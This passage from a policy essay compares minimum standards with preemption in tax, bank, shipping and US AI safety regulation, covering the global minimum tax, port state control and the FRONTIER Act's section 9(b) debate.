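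A single tax rate for both countries eliminates the small country's advantage. Kanbur and Keen found that the small country loses from any common rate between the two original taxes, while both countries gain from a minimum rate in the same range. They also concluded that the best response to open borders may be to do nothing.

These results depend on the market. In *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, Yasar (2025) let pre-tax prices differ between the countries and found that a common rate can then help the small country, and that a minimum rate can reduce a country's revenue.

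Safety rules differ from taxes because the government doesn't receive what a developer spends on tests. But strict states may respond to a minimum standard as the large country does. When the laxest state has to become stricter, the others are less likely to lose developers to it and can tighten their own rules.

### What a floor leaves open

In the earlier ten-state example, a safety rule costs a developer 40 and prevents 80 in harm. Suppose every state must now apply at least a basic rule that costs 20 and prevents 40 in harm. Moving to the laxest state then saves the developer only 20. If moving costs 25, the developer stays and its state can keep the full rule. If moving costs 15, the developer may leave, but competition can't push any state below the basic rule, which still prevents 40 in harm.

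As before, a strict state can also keep the developer by relaxing its rule until complying costs no more than moving to the rival state with the laxest rule and complying there.

| Cost of moving | Most a state's rule can cost with no floor | With a floor of 20 | With one national rule of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

A minimum standard raises the limit on what a state can require before developers leave by the amount of the minimum itself. If protection rises in proportion to cost, a state whose developers can move for 15 can prevent 70 in harm with the minimum, compared with 30 without it. A single national rule that states can neither weaken nor exceed prevents 40. That is more than the 30 that competition without a minimum would prevent when moving costs 15, but less than the 50 it would prevent when moving costs 25.

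A minimum safety standard leaves competition above the minimum as strong as before. With or without the standard, the compliance costs a state adds beyond those of its laxest rival can't exceed the cost of moving there, so the state can't impose much more useless paperwork than it could without a minimum. The standard stops developers from escaping wasteful requirements only if those requirements are part of the standard itself.

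### How a floor can go wrong

If half of the basic rule's cost of 20 paid for forms that nobody reads, developers in all ten states would waste 10 each. No state could drop the forms and show that doing so was harmless. Howell fears a bad rule without rivals, and a floor creates that risk only for the requirements it contains. Legislators can reduce the risk by keeping the floor short and giving it an expiry date. A weak floor can also make safety worse if it applies to the wrong company, as in Laufer's model of a developer and a specialist.

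Another objection comes from Brennan and Buchanan, who argue that governments that agree on a common tax behave like a cartel. The argument is weaker for safety rules, because governments keep tax revenue but don't keep the money a developer spends on testing. Governments may still favor a minimum standard that enlarges their agencies, and large developers may favor one that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

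The third danger is that states will compete through lax enforcement instead of lax rules, as Konisky and Woods found among states that had to follow federal mining and pollution standards. If a state checks so rarely that a developer expects to lose only 5 by ignoring a minimum standard that costs 20 to meet, the developer will ignore it. A minimum standard therefore works better if somebody other than the host state can enforce it.

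### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax does this by letting other countries collect the tax that a low-tax country doesn't collect. More than 130 countries agreed to the plan in 2021. It applies to corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims for a tax of at least 15 percent in each country where they earn profits.

Suppose the minimum tax rate is 15 percent and a German group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. That country can collect the missing 10 itself. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company. If the parent's country hasn't adopted the tax, other countries where the group operates can. A low tax rate therefore mostly gives money away to other governments. Companies may exclude some profit from the minimum tax in proportion to their payroll and equipment, so countries can still compete a little for factories and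 staff.

Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced one of 15 percent for large multinational groups. In a 2024 simulation, OECD economists estimated that the global minimum tax would cut the share of multinationals' profits taxed below 15 percent from about 36 percent to about 7 percent. The simulation assumed that the tax would also reach American companies.

The United States helped negotiate the agreement, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force there, and Republicans in Congress then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 members gave way that June. In January 2026 the wider group of countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the two rules that let other countries collect missing tax, on the ground that the United States has minimum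 taxes of its own.

An American group in Ireland still pays Ireland's 15 percent, because countries may still collect the minimum on profits earned there. But if the group earns profits in a country that doesn't collect the minimum, no third country can collect the difference. The main American tax on foreign profits combines them across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

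Countries have found other ways to attract companies. Vietnam set up a fund at the end of 2024 that pays part of large investors' costs. The agreement allows this because it counts certain tax credits that governments pay out in cash as income instead of as a tax cut. If a company earns 100, pays 15 in tax and gets back 10 as such a credit, its official tax rate is 15 out of 110, or 13.6 percent, although it has paid only 5 net. It then owes another 1.5 to reach the 15 percent minimum, for a total of 6.5.

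The tax shows that a floor can bind countries that would have preferred to stay below it. It also shows that a powerful country can get its own companies exempted from part of the floor, which matters for AI because most of the leading developers are American. A missing tax is easier to correct than a missing safety test, because Germany can collect the 10 a year later, but running the test after an accident can't prevent that accident.

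### Banks that lend abroad

Banks have had an international minimum capital standard since 1988, when regulators from the leading economies agreed in Basel that banks operating across borders should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Countries still differed in how they applied this rule, which other businesses they let banks enter and how closely they supervised banks.

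Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. Banks from 26 countries had claims of almost $34 trillion on 120 other countries in 2007, up from $1.3 trillion in 1990, according to slides by Houston and colleagues.

Lax rules alone weren't enough to attract large inflows of money, though. Houston and colleagues found that differences in regulation mattered much more if the receiving country was a developed one that protected property and creditors well. This helps explain why Spencer's dollar deposits collected in London and not in Grand Cayman. It also suggests that an AI developer would be more tempted by a lax state with good courts, power and engineers than by one without them.

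In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell compared lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries with the rules in each bank's home country. Banks had lower lending standards abroad if they faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home or if their home markets were easier for rivals to enter. Higher capital requirements at home had a weaker effect in the same direction. The pattern was stronger where home supervisors were less effective, and it remained after the researchers accounted for the rules of the country where the bank was lending.

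Strict bank regulation can push some risk abroad even if no bank moves its head office. Similarly, an AI developer might respond to strict testing rules at home by trying out its riskier systems on foreign customers.

Other researchers read the evidence more favorably. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought a majority stake in a foreign bank. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those of the banks they bought. But the banks' share prices rose more on announcement when the buyer came from a stricter country, so investors apparently expected these deals to create value. Karolyi concluded in an article for the London School of Economics that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern.

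However, rising share prices don't show whether depositors and taxpayers were safer after these deals, because a bank's owners can gain from risks that savers bear, as in Sinn's model.

The three studies show that competition continued over the rules the Basel minimum didn't cover. They can't show how much good the minimum did, because none of them compares banks with and without an international minimum.

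### Ships under lax flags

Shipping has one of the oldest markets in safety regimes. A ship is subject to the safety law of the country whose flag it flies, and an owner can choose almost any flag for a fee. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. Treaties set minimum standards for matters such as lifeboats and oil pollution, but the flag country is mainly responsible for enforcing them, and its fees come from the owners it is supposed to regulate.

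In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it. The countries also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors have detained ships under each flag over three years. Ships that inspectors consider high-risk, partly because of their flag, face an inspection about every six months, while low-risk ships can go two years or more without one. A ship under a black-listed flag loses access to all the ports in the group if inspectors detain it for a third time within three years.

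An owner who chooses a lax flag still saves money on the flag country's own checks but expects more delays in European ports, and a day of delay can cost a large ship tens of thousands of dollars. A registry that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to get off the black list. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years.

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff, 2008) analyzed 4,080 inspections by the Swedish authorities from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of faults on a ship fell by about 63 percent between one inspection and the next. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a ship with an unusually bad first inspection tends to do better at its second even if nobody repairs much.

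Elizabeth DeSombre argues in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that pressure of this kind led many lax registries to raise their standards, though not to the level of the strictest countries. The theory of floors predicts this result when moving is easy. Shipowners can change flags with some paperwork, so most registries settle not far above the minimum.

Port inspections only reach ships that need the ports. Many of the old tankers that have carried Russian oil since Western governments restricted the trade in 2022 stay out of European ports and fly the flags of countries with little capacity to check them. Similarly, European safety rules are easier to enforce against an AI developer that wants European customers than against one that publishes a model for anyone to download or uses it only inside the company.

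### Congress looks for a national standard

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led the first major attempt in Congress to limit state AI laws. The proposal would have banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years without setting a federal minimum standard. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, argued that Congress shouldn't block states from protecting people until it had passed protections itself. Several Republican governors also objected. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

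After Executive Order 14365 put pressure on the states, the White House published a framework for legislation on March 20, 2026. According to Lennett, the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and could decide where data centers go and set rules for their own use of AI. The White House opposed a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. The framework was therefore fairly definite about limiting the states but much less definite about federal protection.

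Blackburn's own draft, also from March, left more room for state law. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that the draft would displace a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one. A developer can often obey both the federal rule and a stricter state rule without conflict, so this approach can work much like a minimum standard.

#### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. In return, states couldn't enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models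 for three years.

In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan told Hendrix (2026) that she would accept preemption only alongside the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without one would be a moratorium. States would keep their power over how people use AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. She expected the three-year limit to force Congress to check whether the law was working.

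Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports.

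The draft's effect on existing state laws was unclear. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* states that the draft wouldn't override state laws on the most powerful models. But Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the change as raising the leading state rules to national standards. Roll Call notes that the draft itself doesn't distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

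#### The FRONTIER Act and section 9(b)

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of them passed the House Science Committee in July, and that the safety rules went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) said the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules.

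The federal standard in the bill is more demanding than California's SB 813. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the full text published by Lori Trahan's office, sets duties that rise with a developer's size. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The government would have to revoke the organization's license if models it had verified lacked adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the organization had spotted the problem and recommended a proper remedy. This resembles vigilant pay in Bova's simulation, which also penalized inspectors for what they missed. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the organization only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

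Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date.

The bill doesn't define "new", so its meaning is uncertain. The word might protect laws that states already have. But section 9(b) also bars states from *enforcing* such obligations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets.

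Two gaps could have left people with less protection than before:

- ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the limit on state laws would apply at once, while the market for verification organizations would take years to develop.
- The federal duties cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, but section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring incident reports from a company too small for the federal rules. The section's headings refer to "frontier AI", so a court might read it more narrowly.

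The bill would address weak enforcement by letting state attorneys general opt to receive the safety reports and sue developers that break the federal rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer couldn't escape by moving to a state that never sues, because other states could still sue. Port inspections work similarly, since a ship has to satisfy inspectors at the ports it visits as well as the country where it is registered.

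### Trahan's change to a floor

On November 19, 2026, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version. The new version replaces the limit in section 9(b) with floor preemption, which leaves stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan hadn't yet released the full text. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

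The states' deadlines for reporting incidents show what difference the change makes. Suppose, for illustration, that federal law gave developers seven days.

| State rule | Seven days as a floor | Seven days as a ceiling | Seven days as the only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | Stands | Gives way | Gives way |
| California: usually 15 days | Gives way | Stands | Gives way |

If courts had applied the bill as introduced to existing laws, it would have had roughly the effect in the last column. Under a floor, a state such as Utah could require a report within two days, and other states could see whether this improved safety. Under a ceiling or a single rule, Congress would have to change the federal law before anyone could try it.

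#### Who wants what

A floor would still leave developers with several laws to follow, which is the industry's main complaint. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. He argued that conflicting requirements hurt small companies most and could lead some services to leave certain states. CCIA's chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure relies on the group's own assumptions.

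The privacy group EPIC wants Congress to build on the strongest state laws. Its director, Alan Butler, said on the same panel that a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard, with courts resolving any direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

The governors took a position between the two. On November 22, the National Governors Association recommended that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, proposed a similar division to the panel, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states handling matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

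This division fits Tiebout's exception for large spillovers, since an AI catastrophe would have very large ones. That doesn't mean states should have no rules on catastrophic risk. A stricter state rule also protects people elsewhere, and its cost falls on developers that could leave the state's market if they found the rule too burdensome.

#### Which law is more protective

Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one, which Broadband Breakfast lists among the open questions about Trahan's proposal. This is easy for a single deadline but harder for a whole law. If the federal deadline were seven days, California's law would be weaker for most incidents, where its deadline is longer, but stronger for emergencies, where its deadline is 24 hours. A judge comparing the laws as a whole could find either one stronger, while a judge comparing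 them clause by clause would keep California's emergency deadline but not its longer one.

Sometimes it isn't clear which of two laws is more protective, even when comparing a single clause. A law that requires developers to publish more about their safety tests helps outsiders check them, but it might also help attackers find weaknesses. A developer could argue in court that such a law is less protective than a federal law that keeps the details secret.

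American law offers two models. In one, federal rules on medical privacy let stricter state laws stand and define "more stringent" in some detail, for example as giving patients more access to their own records. Courts then settle disputes. This protects states from political pressure in Washington, but a developer and a state might have to wait years to find out which rule applies.

California has to ask the Environmental Protection Agency for permission to set its own car exhaust standards. The agency compares California's standards as a whole with the federal ones, and it can refuse only on limited grounds. This process can give a clearer answer about whether a state rule is allowed before it takes effect, but it also lets national politics influence the decision. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that revoked three of California's permissions, and California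 sued. If a federal agency had the same power over AI laws, an administration that disliked strict state rules could turn the federal minimum into a maximum by refusing to recognize any of them as more protective.
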